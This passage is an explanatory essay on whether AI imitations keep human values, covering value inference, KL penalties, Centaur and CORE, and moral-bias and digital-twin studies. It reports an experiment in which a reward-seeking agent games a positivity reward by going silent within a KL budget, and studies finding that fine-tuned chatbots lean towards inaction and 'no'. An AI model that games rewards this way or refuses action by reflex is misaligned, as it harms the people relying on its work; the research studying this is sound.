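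That planner is absurd, and the usual way to rule out absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. If a planner and a set of values together fit a person's behaviour, running the planner on the values reproduces that behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few extra lines of code can turn the behaviour into an absurd explanation, such as that she values nothing and acts out a fixed script, or that she values doing exactly what she does for its own sake. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any can be.

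Exactly the same behavior also fits the opposite of the sensible explanation, in which the administrator wants patients to suffer but always picks the worst means to that end. The program for this explanation is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether she is kind and competent or cruel and incompetent.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, though they present this as a conjecture. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational.

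Their poker story gives a more realistic example of ambiguity. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely. But he has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her values in the two stories are opposites. We could tell them apart by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. If his hand were weaker, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted to flatter him.

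The same thing could happen in a hospital where another administrator's record shows that she sends the nurse to a silent ward only when 90% of its patients' hours of discomfort exceeds the vocal ward's total. She may value all patients equally but notice only 90% of the discomfort on silent wards, or she may notice all of it but give each hour there only 90% of the weight. Then the hospital installs monitors that report discomfort accurately, and she trusts them.

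| Situation | Silent ward (hours) | Vocal ward (hours) | If she values all equally but misses some discomfort | If she misses nothing but values silent patients less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitors | 10 | 4 | Silent ward | Silent ward |
| Before monitors | 10 | 8 | Silent ward | Silent ward |
| Before monitors | 10 | 9.5 | Vocal ward | Vocal ward |
| After monitors | 10 | 9.5 | Silent ward | Vocal ward |

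Twenty years of files from before the monitors would fit both explanations perfectly, so a copy that had learned the wrong one would make no mistakes until the monitors arrived.

A single new observation can settle the matter here, but none could settle the harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the absurd explanations still fit. An observer who knew that much could imitate her exactly without knowing her values. So the theorem doesn't show that imitations have distorted values, but it is a problem for systems that try to infer someone's values in order to serve them better than she does herself. Whatever such a system does, if it has only the record of her behavior, it can't rule out values by which its shortfall would be at least half the largest possible.

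People regularly infer one another's motives, so they must be using something besides the record of behavior and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additional premises normative assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman) gives an example: somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this isn't a good thing. A full list would be far too long to write by hand. A language model may pick up many such assumptions from novels and gossip, which the theorem doesn't rule out. But taking people's word about what they want is itself a normative assumption, and it would be a poor one for the administrator if she sounded kinder in her memos than she was in her decisions.

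### Staying close to an imitation

Developers use the KL penalty to keep a rewarded agent close to the imitation it started from, which they call the base policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives what the best policy looks like under this penalty:

new probability of an action ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base policy gives some action a probability of 1 in 10,000, its reward is one point higher than that of anything else, and β is 0.1. The exponential factor is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the action's probability rises to 69%. If the administrator would never take the action, an exact imitation gives it a probability of zero, and no reward can raise zero. An inexact imitation has no such protection, even if its error is only 1 in 10,000.

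Cohen and colleagues point out that two policies can each be close to a third in KL divergence without being close to each other. Suppose the administrator never takes a certain action, the base policy and the rewarded agent each take it once in 2,000 decisions, and all three otherwise behave alike. The divergence from the administrator to the base policy is only 0.0005 nats, and the divergence from the agent to the base policy is zero. But the divergence from the agent to the administrator is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action she never takes. Training an imitation keeps the divergence from the administrator to the base policy small, and the penalty limits the divergence from the agent to the base policy, but safety depends on the divergence from the agent to the administrator.

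Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitation, which considers every hypothesis that a computer could run and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Suppose the hospital has never had a cyberattack. For every hypothesis about the administrator, there is another that agrees with it until the first attack and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The files fit both equally well because they contain no attack. If the extra instructions take 20 bits to write, the imitation has to give the strange hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. An agent can then switch to the strange behaviour for the rest of its life while adding a total of about 14 nats to its KL divergence from the imitation.

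This penalty doesn't depend on how careful the administrator is, and adding more files hardly raises it. More files would raise it only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that such events run out extraordinarily slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem guarantees that a nearly reward-maximising policy is close to the imitation, which is dangerous only if pursuing the reward that far does harm.

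Nobody can run the ideal imitation, so the researchers tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy of Mixtral played a student, and an agent playing the teacher received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The agent had a fixed budget of KL divergence from ordinary Mixtral for the whole 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave silence a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence and almost none to maintain it.

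With 10 nats the agent did the same thing less reliably. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. So the agent was probably further from human teachers than from the model of them. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated ordinary Mixtral's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in about 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in about 89%. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, so the researchers advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

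The experiment shows that a simple, inhuman habit can incur only a small KL penalty, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded here, whereas the theorem requires reward-seeking behaviour to be simple in general. The experiment also involved only a few training runs on a model that is now old and weak. Still, Cohen and colleagues don't recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, which adds up the differences in probability. Under a limit on that distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base policy is an exact imitation.

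### Imitations that ask

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) explains how an imitation can decide when to ask the person it imitates for help. The imitation keeps a set of plausible models of the person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action, and asks her with the remaining probability. Suppose one plausible model of the administrator gives ward A a probability of 90% and ward B 10%, while another gives A 60% and B 40%. The imitation picks A with a probability of 60% and B with 10%, and asks her with the remaining 30%.

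As long as the true model of the administrator is in the set, the imitation never gives an action a higher probability than she does. If she would never do something, the imitation won't do it unasked. This fixes the KL penalty, because an agent that stays within 10 nats of this imitation is also within 10 nats of the administrator.

An imitation that asked for help with everything would be safe but useless. The three researchers prove that requests for help become rare over time, and that events which would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitation. They also simulated a travel agent whose three clients leave if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitation started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of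 the 20 runs.

The proven limit on how often the imitation asks is much weaker than the simulation's result. It applies to the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking. With the simulation's settings and equal initial weight on every model, the limit is roughly 10⁵⁰. Even if the imitation had asked at every step, the sum would have reached only 32,768. The limit is so high because the imitation was set to consider even very improbable models, so that it wouldn't discard the true one. The researchers call the limit's dependence on this setting "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof exists.

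The guarantee also requires the true model to be among the candidates from the beginning, which the researchers concede is often unrealistic. A hospital could approximate the method by training several networks and asking the administrator whenever they disagree. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible models. Ten networks trained on the same files might all undervalue sedated patients to the same degree. They would then agree on the wrong ward, and the hospital would not ask the administrator.

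## Experiments with models trained on human choices

Researchers can look for hidden differences like these in a real imitation, Centaur, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Before each choice, Centaur received the instructions, everything the participant had seen so far, and the participant's earlier choices and their results. Training reduced its log loss on the key that the participant pressed next.

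Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments outside the training data. One changed the story of a training task from spaceships to magic carpets. Another offered three slot machines, while the most similar training experiment offered two. A third used logic puzzles based on the American law school admission test, although Centaur had not trained on any logical reasoning tasks. The table gives the average loss per choice for Centaur, for Llama before fine-tuning, and for specialised models, each designed by psychologists for one kind of task.

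| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic puzzles | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and a loss of 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its margin was widest on the task with three slot machines, partly because the specialised model had learned from the task with two machines and transferred badly.

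Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They present the model as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They also concede that their data on human behaviour lean heavily towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

### Forecasting a choice and making one

Every test in the table measures predictive performance, which is how well a model forecasts a person's next choice given that person's real earlier choices. Generative performance is how human-like the model's behaviour is when it is given only its own earlier choices. A very crude model can predict well and still fail completely at generating human-like behaviour.

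Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines a hundred times. Machine 1 pays out on 80% of plays and machine 2 on 20%, and after 50 plays the odds swap without warning. An idealised player stays on machine 1 until play 55, decides that it has got worse, and switches to machine 2 for the rest. A repetition model predicts, with a fixed probability, that each choice will match the one before. It is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. With the probability set at 98/99, its average loss is about 0.06 nats, compared with 0.69 for giving each machine a 50% chance.

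When the repetition model chooses the machines itself, it repeats its own previous choice instead of the player's. Payouts don't affect its choices, so it doesn't respond to the swap. It rarely changes machine, and then only at random. Its forecasts looked good only because the player adapted and the model copied her one play late. This is an extreme case of the problem that makes errors compound once a copy has to continue from the results of its own decisions.

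A copy of the hospital administrator that always sent the nurse to the same ward as the day before would predict the administrator's choices well whenever one ward needed help for weeks at a time. If the hospital put the copy in charge, it would keep the nurse where she was during an outbreak on another ward. The patients there might well conclude that the copy cared less about them, but it gives no weight to anyone. Generative failure can therefore be mistaken for value distortion.

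Binz and colleagues recognised that acting alone is a much stronger test, and they tried it on three tasks, including the horizon task. In this task, participants first play two slot machines four times as instructed, then get either one free choice or six. Exploring the less familiar machine is more worthwhile with six choices left, because participants have time to use what they learn. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8, and Centaur sought out information to a similar extent. However, the test of equal scores was loose, because it allowed a gap of up to three points either way, slightly more than the standard deviation among the human scores.

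Another was the two-step task, in which each spaceship usually flies to one planet and occasionally to the other. When a rare flight ends in treasure, some people choose the same ship again because it succeeded, while others switch because the other ship usually goes to that planet. Centaur's simulated runs included both kinds of player and mixtures of the two, as the human data did. In the last task, participants tried to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial agent in economic games. Like the original participants, Centaur predicted people's moves well (64% correct) and the artificial agent's badly (35%).

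### Centaur on its own

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) were less impressed with Centaur. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, they tested its forecasts and its independent behaviour on three tasks to see whether it could stand in for human participants when researchers try out new experiments.

Their reversal task used the same slot machines as the example above, with the odds swapping after 50 plays. The choices that the models had to forecast didn't come from people. The researchers generated them with the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard formula for learning from reward. It keeps a value V for each machine, and after every play it moves the value of the chosen machine part of the way towards the result r, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

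new V = old V + α × (r − old V).

The researchers set α to 0.5, so a machine's value goes from 0.5 to 0.75 after a win, or to 0.25 after a loss. The simulated player usually picks the machine with the higher value, so its choices move to machine 2 soon after the swap.

Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama. But when each model played the game itself, Llama switched machines more like the simulated player did, while Centaur's switching was weak and varied widely between runs. In some runs Centaur settled on machine 1 and never switched, and in others it chose machine 1 between 40% and 60% of the time, much as random play would.

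Centaur predicted choices better than the Llama models but played worse. Fine-tuning on human choices may not be the only reason. According to the supplement, the Llama models in the test were the Instruct versions, which have had further training in following instructions, whereas Binz and colleagues describe building Centaur on a pretrained model. That further training may favour sensible answers, such as moving to the machine that pays. The data were also synthetic, so they show a departure from one formula for human learning, not from people themselves. Still, people generally switch machines within several plays of such a swap, so the runs in which Centaur never did are hard to call human-like.

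For the horizon task, the researchers had real data from 31 people. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as the Rescorla-Wagner model did. When Centaur acted alone, it didn't explore more when it had more choices left, and its choices didn't improve over the six free plays as people's do. Binz and colleagues, by contrast, reported human-like exploration on the same task. The two teams used different measures, and a model can earn a human-like total, or show a human-like average tendency to seek information, without exploring at the moments when a person would. That might explain the disagreement, though neither team has shown that it does.

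The last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur hadn't been trained on. Participants match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and the rule changes from time to time. Centaur made far more errors than people. It kept using a rule after feedback that the rule was wrong, and it abandoned rules that were working. A specialised model beat it at both forecasting and acting, although that model's settings had been fitted to 80% of the participants in the same study.

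These failures raise a concern for the hospital that a low forecasting score wouldn't. They involve whether a copy responds when its own decisions turn out badly, which the hospital can't learn from the staffing files.

### Does predicting choices model thought?

Some critics would object to Centaur even if it had passed all three tasks. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe it as a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They argue that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, which rule out some patterns of behaviour. For example, ACT-R and Soar, two long-established computer models of how people think, both rule out memories that become easier to recall as time passes and habits that strengthen without reward. Centaur could learn to reproduce data with either pattern, so its success with human data doesn't tell us how human minds work.

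They also point out that nobody has tested people on the written versions of the experiments given to Centaur, whereas the original participants often saw pictures and worked under time pressure. They note that the first version of the work, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), made a stronger claim to have unified human cognition than the published paper does.

The group went further in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Centaur has only ever done one task, continuing a story about a participant, and that an infallible judge comparing its 160 experiments in pairs would find no difference within any of the 12,720 pairs. Much of this follows from their definition of a task, which includes the procedure an agent uses, so a system that applies one procedure to everything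 is bound to do badly under it.

The comparison to a reader finishing someone else's story is still useful for thinking about values. Centaur gains nothing when a slot machine pays out. It was trained to predict the choices of people who wanted points, so anything in it that resembles wanting points is part of that prediction. On the reversal task, it had no person's choices to base its predictions on, and in some runs the interest in points seems to have disappeared.

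Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call it an "ascription fallacy" to treat human-level results as evidence of human-like processes. They gave other language models background information about the two-step task but didn't train them on people's choices in it. Some fit almost as well as Centaur, with no statistically significant difference. Predicting choices well on this task evidently doesn't require what Centaur learned from the ten million human choices it was trained on.

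Namazova and colleagues take the milder view that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, provided it behaves as people would. A hospital can't check that behaviour in every situation that matters, so it also has to consider what the simulator's forecasts depend on.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, investigated this by fine-tuning fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data. Earlier studies by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding had suggested that such models lean on shortcuts, because much of their accuracy survived when the prompt lacked the instructions or contained little except past choices. Oh and Gobet removed information step by step in 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

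retention = (loss from guessing − loss with the altered prompt) / (loss from guessing − loss with the full prompt).

Without the instructions, retention was 0.84. When the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and earned with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", retention fell to −0.12, worse than guessing. With only past choices and a minimal instruction, retention was −0.26. The researchers conclude that the models depend on the content of the experiment and that the history of choices isn't enough.

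The first half of that conclusion seems secure, but the second is less so because the researchers didn't retrain the models on the altered prompts. The models scored below chance, which suggests that the strange wording misled them. A model trained on past choices alone might have done much better.

Oh and Gobet's comparison of familiar and new experiments bears more directly on distribution shift. On the familiar ones, eight of the models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters had average losses within 0.028 nats of one another, and the smallest nearly matched Centaur. On eighteen new experiments, the same eight models' average losses spanned 0.244 nats. On familiar experiments, all fourteen models beat the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did so on new ones. Someone choosing a model by its score on familiar experiments would have had little warning of these differences.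 Oh and Gobet therefore recommend such models for estimating how much of people's behaviour is predictable within the kinds of experiment the models were trained on, and don't offer them as theories of cognition.

### A smaller model and a harder test

Two of Centaur's developers have since moved closer to the critics' position. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) call Centaur a black box and say that fitting choices well is necessary but not sufficient for a model of cognition. They built their new model, CORE, from established ideas about memory. It has about 450,000 parameters, less than a hundred-thousandth as many as Centaur. Each of its six layers stores associations that fade with time. A layer records the difference between its input and its prediction, the same idea as r − V in the Rescorla-Wagner formula.

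CORE was trained on about seven million choices from 137 experiments. On participants it hadn't seen, its average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.65 for Centaur. Part of that gap probably arises because CORE had trained on other participants in every experiment in the test, while Centaur's training data came from an older and smaller collection.

Binz and Schulz also had CORE act alone, playing the participants in 47 experiments, and checked for 67 effects that the original studies had reported. CORE reproduced 50 of them, including all 11 on exploration and 10 of the 11 on learning from reward, the areas in which Namazova and colleagues had faulted Centaur. It did worse on planning, reproducing four of six effects. These results partly address the complaint about generative performance, at least for the kinds of experiments CORE was trained on. The complaint about mechanism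 is also only partly addressed, since Binz and Schulz acknowledge that CORE's computations are not interpretable, although its principles are.

### Risk, patience and fairness

Sensitivity to reward, exploration and flexibility are at most components of values. The administrator's copy could respond promptly whenever a ward's needs changed and still give a silent patient's discomfort only nine-tenths of its full weight. Experiments on risk, waiting for a larger reward and the treatment of other people come closer to measuring values.

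Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on moral decisions from the Moral Machine, a large study of whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and on economic games between players. Neither was in its training data. They report that Centaur captured human behaviour in both, more consistently than smaller models or models without fine-tuning. But this was another test of average fit, which can hide errors on close trade-offs.

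The evidence on patience is indirect. In one experiment that Oh and Gobet used, people chose between money now and more money later, and each answer determined the next offer, so that the offers approached the point where the person was indifferent. Shuffling the earlier trials changed the models' predictions in this task, but hardly changed them in a separate task where people picked the odd one out of three objects. Oh and Gobet take this as a sign that the models' predictions reflect the structure of each task, since every offer in the money experiment depends on the previous answer. But if a person's patience stayed the same, a model could infer it from the offers and answers in any order. The models may therefore have been following the pattern of the offers rather than inferring how patient the person was.

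CORE offers the most direct evidence on risk, reproducing 9 of 13 effects in experiments on risk and waiting. Among its failures, it didn't take fewer risks in a setting that made people wary of losses than in one that made them eager for gains. In language and social judgement it reproduced 7 of 12 effects. It missed the effect of wording on people's answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Binz and Schulz suspect that many of the failures in this group come from a lack of general knowledge, because CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments, which would make them failures of skill. Of the 17 effects CORE missed overall, six went in the right direction but fell short of statistical significance.

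The successes are also hard to interpret because Binz and Schulz counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and went in the same direction as in people. Suppose people take a gamble 60% of the time in one setting and 40% in another, while the copy takes it 52% and 48% of the time. In a large enough study, this would count as reproducing the effect, even though the setting affects the copy only a fifth as much. This scoring method can't detect value distortion, which is a systematic difference in degree.

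Most people who want an imitation will start from a ready-made assistant instead of a model like CORE. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their assistant versions on almost 26 million responses from 208,000 people. The assistants predicted people's responses less accurately. For models trained to follow instructions, the average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it has grown from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The difference was largest for language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the rules of thumb that people use. Further training can also improve predictions, as Centaur's did even on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations.

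The same study tested whether describing a participant helps models predict that person's choices. The descriptions included age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available. They barely changed the forecasts, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. If a hospital described its administrator to an assistant to have it imitate her, the result would probably be closer to a generic administrator.

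These collections also cannot show whether a copy preserves a person's values across different kinds of decisions. Oh and Gobet point out that each participant appears in only one experiment, so nobody can check whether a copy of someone who is cautious with money would be equally cautious about other things.

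## Experiments comparing the values of language models with those of people

To check whether a copy keeps one person's values, we need many answers from that person, which collections like Centaur's don't provide. Most researchers instead compare a model with a group. They give the same dilemmas to the model and to a few hundred people, then look for systematic differences between their answers. Others have begun to build a digital twin of each participant and compare the twin with that participant.

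Comparing a model with a group's average is a weaker test of imitation than comparing it with individuals, because a model could match the average exactly and still resemble no one in the group. Still, if a model chooses to help more often than Americans do on average, its choices must differ from those of some Americans.

### The same dilemmas for models and people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies comparing the values of language models with those of people. The researchers tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, sometimes asking for advice and sometimes asking the model to answer as a participant would. A model that gives advice isn't imitating anyone, since good advice may differ from what most people would do. But *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral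 advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the main biases appeared however the researchers prompted the models.

The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought, and in these the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In these the models usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning a tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. Dolan adds that the models endorsed inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so strict rule-following can't fully explain this.

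Cheung and colleagues then varied the wording of the question with 474 new participants, keeping the physical action the same. Suppose the spare nurse is on the surgical ward and somebody asks the administrator's copy, "Should I move her to the dementia ward?" A copy with omission bias tends to answer no. It also tends to answer yes to "Should I leave her where she is?", so its two answers agree. A copy that leans towards the word "no" would answer no to both questions and contradict itself. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that most of the models leaned towards "no" in this way, but that GPT-4o and people didn't.

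Both biases appeared again in a study with 491 people that used everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question, while the models' answers differed by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

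404 Media also reports that the models were more altruistic than people only when helping others meant carrying on as before. The questions included whether to leave a job you hate that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. Averaged over both kinds of question, the models chose it about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for people.

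In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the stage of training that causes these biases. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the version fine-tuned as a chatbot and with Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in experiments. According to Dolan, the chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur showed neither. The researchers conclude that the biases likely come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Maier told Dolan that, paradoxically, the biases came from trying to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. The result fits Binz and colleagues' finding that assistants predict people's responses less accurately than base models do.

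If that is right, a hospital could avoid some distortion by building the administrator's copy from a base model. But the evidence comes from one family of models, and a model can lack these two biases without having human values, for example if it answers more or less at random.

Other work gives some support for the models' reluctance to act. *Do no harm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a nine-item questionnaire. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 scored far below people on accepting harm to some for the benefit of others. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, however, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier research, and both models switched between following the rule and seeking the best outcome, depending on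 the scenario. The human data came from 1,675 people, most of them Muslim, so a model could easily be close to that group and far from a sample of Americans, or the reverse.

### What happens when the labels change

Earlier research used the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) generated 50,000 such scenarios as text and asked GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2 model to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-4 received only 10,000 because of the cost. Takemoto then calculated how much each of nine characteristics, such as age or obeying the traffic signal, changed a group's chance of being spared, averaging over the scenario's other features.

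Like people, most of the models preferred saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Their preferences were often stronger than people's, and GPT-4 in particular gave more weight to how many would be saved, whether they were human and whether they were obeying the law. Takemoto suggested that language models may tend to make more uncompromising decisions. That would be a clear case of value distortion, even though the models favour the same side as people.

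PaLM 2 was unusual in slightly preferring to save fewer people. When Takemoto asked why it had sacrificed the larger group in some dilemmas, it often answered that its choice would cause fewer deaths. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but if these were, PaLM 2 had the usual aim of saving more people but lacked skill in judging which group was larger.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the Llama 2 result almost exactly. When they changed only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose (B) in nearly all of its valid answers, and almost every preference reversed.

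A model that chose by label alone could appear to have preferences about people because Takemoto's scenarios didn't balance what appeared under each label. When the groups differed in size, Case 1 saved the larger one about 75% of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favour saving more people. It would also have seemed to favour the old over the young and men over women, because Case 1 usually saved them too.

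Oh and Demberg generated balanced scenarios and tested eight models. Two versions of OLMo picked Case 2 more than 95% of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still had preferences, but many of these differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

The researchers also gave four of the openly available models 16 versions of the prompt, with changes as small as a different separator between the instructions and the scenario. The large Llama 3.1 gave the same answer to all 16 in only 12.6% of dilemmas, although guessing would almost never produce 16 matching answers. The next table covers dilemmas in which the groups differed in one characteristic and gives the percentage in which rewording or relabelling changed the answer.

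| Groups differ only in | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 30 | 45 | 22 |
| Humans or pets | 36 | 56 | 16 |
| Social status | 47 | 59 | 45 |
| Fitness | 55 | 59 | 59 |
| Age | 56 | 54 | 59 |
| Gender | 66 | 67 | 70 |

Oh and Demberg counted an answer as changed if three versions of the prompt didn't all produce the same choice, so random guessing would change 75% of answers. The models came close to that rate on gender. This needn't be a fault, since a person who doesn't care whether the car spares a man or a woman would also answer inconsistently. But people clearly prefer to spare the young, and a model that shared this preference wouldn't change its answers on age so often.

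The preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets are the most stable when the prompt changes, at least in the largest model tested. Reversing the order of the scenarios changed only 4% of the large Llama's answers about humans and pets, but keeping the order and labelling the first scenario "Case 2" and the second "Case 1" changed 54%. These preferences are also the least informative, because nearly everybody would save five people rather than a cat. When Oh and Demberg removed the dilemma, so that one option killed people and the other spared them, the models answered accurately under every wording. The models could therefore follow the instructions, and the conflict between values made their answers unstable.

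Takemoto's claim about uncompromising decisions is unsettled for GPT-4, because Oh and Demberg tested that model on balanced scenarios but tried the reworded prompts only on open models. Cheung and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to the effects of wording, because they varied it deliberately and reported its effect. Averaging over both wordings cancels a constant lean towards "no", and the preference for inaction remains. But a hospital that asked a chatbot about each staffing decision only once, in whatever words came to mind, would have no way to cancel such a lean.

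### Matching each person with a twin

Peng and colleagues ran the largest comparison of people with their own twins. To make each twin, they gave GPT-4.1 a person's earlier answers to over 500 questions about their background, personality, economic preferences and reasoning, and asked it to answer new questions as that person. Then 1,784 people and their twins took part in 19 preregistered studies on topics including hiring, privacy, news and political donations. The studies yielded 164 outcomes to compare.

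Their measure of accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's / length of the scale).

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers on each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

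| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts about the person | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twin's accuracy is 0.748, while random answers reach 0.629. The twin therefore covers about 32% of the distance from random answers to a perfect score, and the model with no information about the person covers 28%. Cautious answers also score well on this measure. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, always marking the midpoint would score 0.75. Real answers aren't spread so evenly, but it isn't reassuring that a twin built from 500 answers scores about the same as a strategy that ignores the question.

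Accuracy, like the rate of agreement for the administrator's two copies, doesn't measure the direction of errors. Correlation can also fail to detect a consistent bias. If every twin's answer about what silent patients deserve is one point too low, the order of the answers doesn't change and the correlation is perfect.

On average across the 164 outcomes, the twins' mean answer differed from the people's by 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of them. Peng and colleagues calculate that the whole collection of twins estimates the human average about as well as a survey of ten people.

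The low correlation, on the other hand, is better evidence of missing information than of distorted values. The researchers trained a conventional prediction program on up to 650 people's real answers to each question, together with everything known about those people. The program learned from answers to the same questions it was tested on, which the twins were not given, but its correlation still stayed below 0.29. Five hundred questionnaire answers, like a diary, leave much about a person unknown.

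### Five ways the twins differ from their originals

Peng and colleagues sorted the differences into five distortions. They identified these by exploring the data afterwards, so the evidence supports them more strongly as descriptions of this set of twins than as general laws.

Insufficient individuation means that the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In a study on redistribution, almost 100% of the twins reported that their father had finished only high school. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.252 from those of the person it imitated, but by only 0.175 from those GPT-4.1 gave with no information about anybody.

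Stereotyping is a related fault. The same twins were only 0.132 away from twins that had received only demographic facts, so each resembled its demographic profile about twice as closely as it resembled the person it imitated. In a study on fees and surcharges, conservatives supported regulation less than liberals did, among both people and twins, but the liberals' twins exaggerated the liberals' support.

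Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. Across all the studies, they did better for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. A hospital that replaced its patient survey with twins would therefore get less accurate information about poorer and less educated patients.

The twins' ideological biases are the most direct evidence of distorted values. Their answers more often described people as fair and trustworthy than their originals' answers did, and showed more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. When choosing an employer, the twins put more weight on sustainability and work-life balance and less on prestige and career development. People harshly judged donors who gave to both political parties, especially when the motive looked selfish, while the twins' judgments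 were more lenient and sometimes favorable. The biases don't all match one side of politics, because the twins were also more likely to agree that people should take care of themselves.

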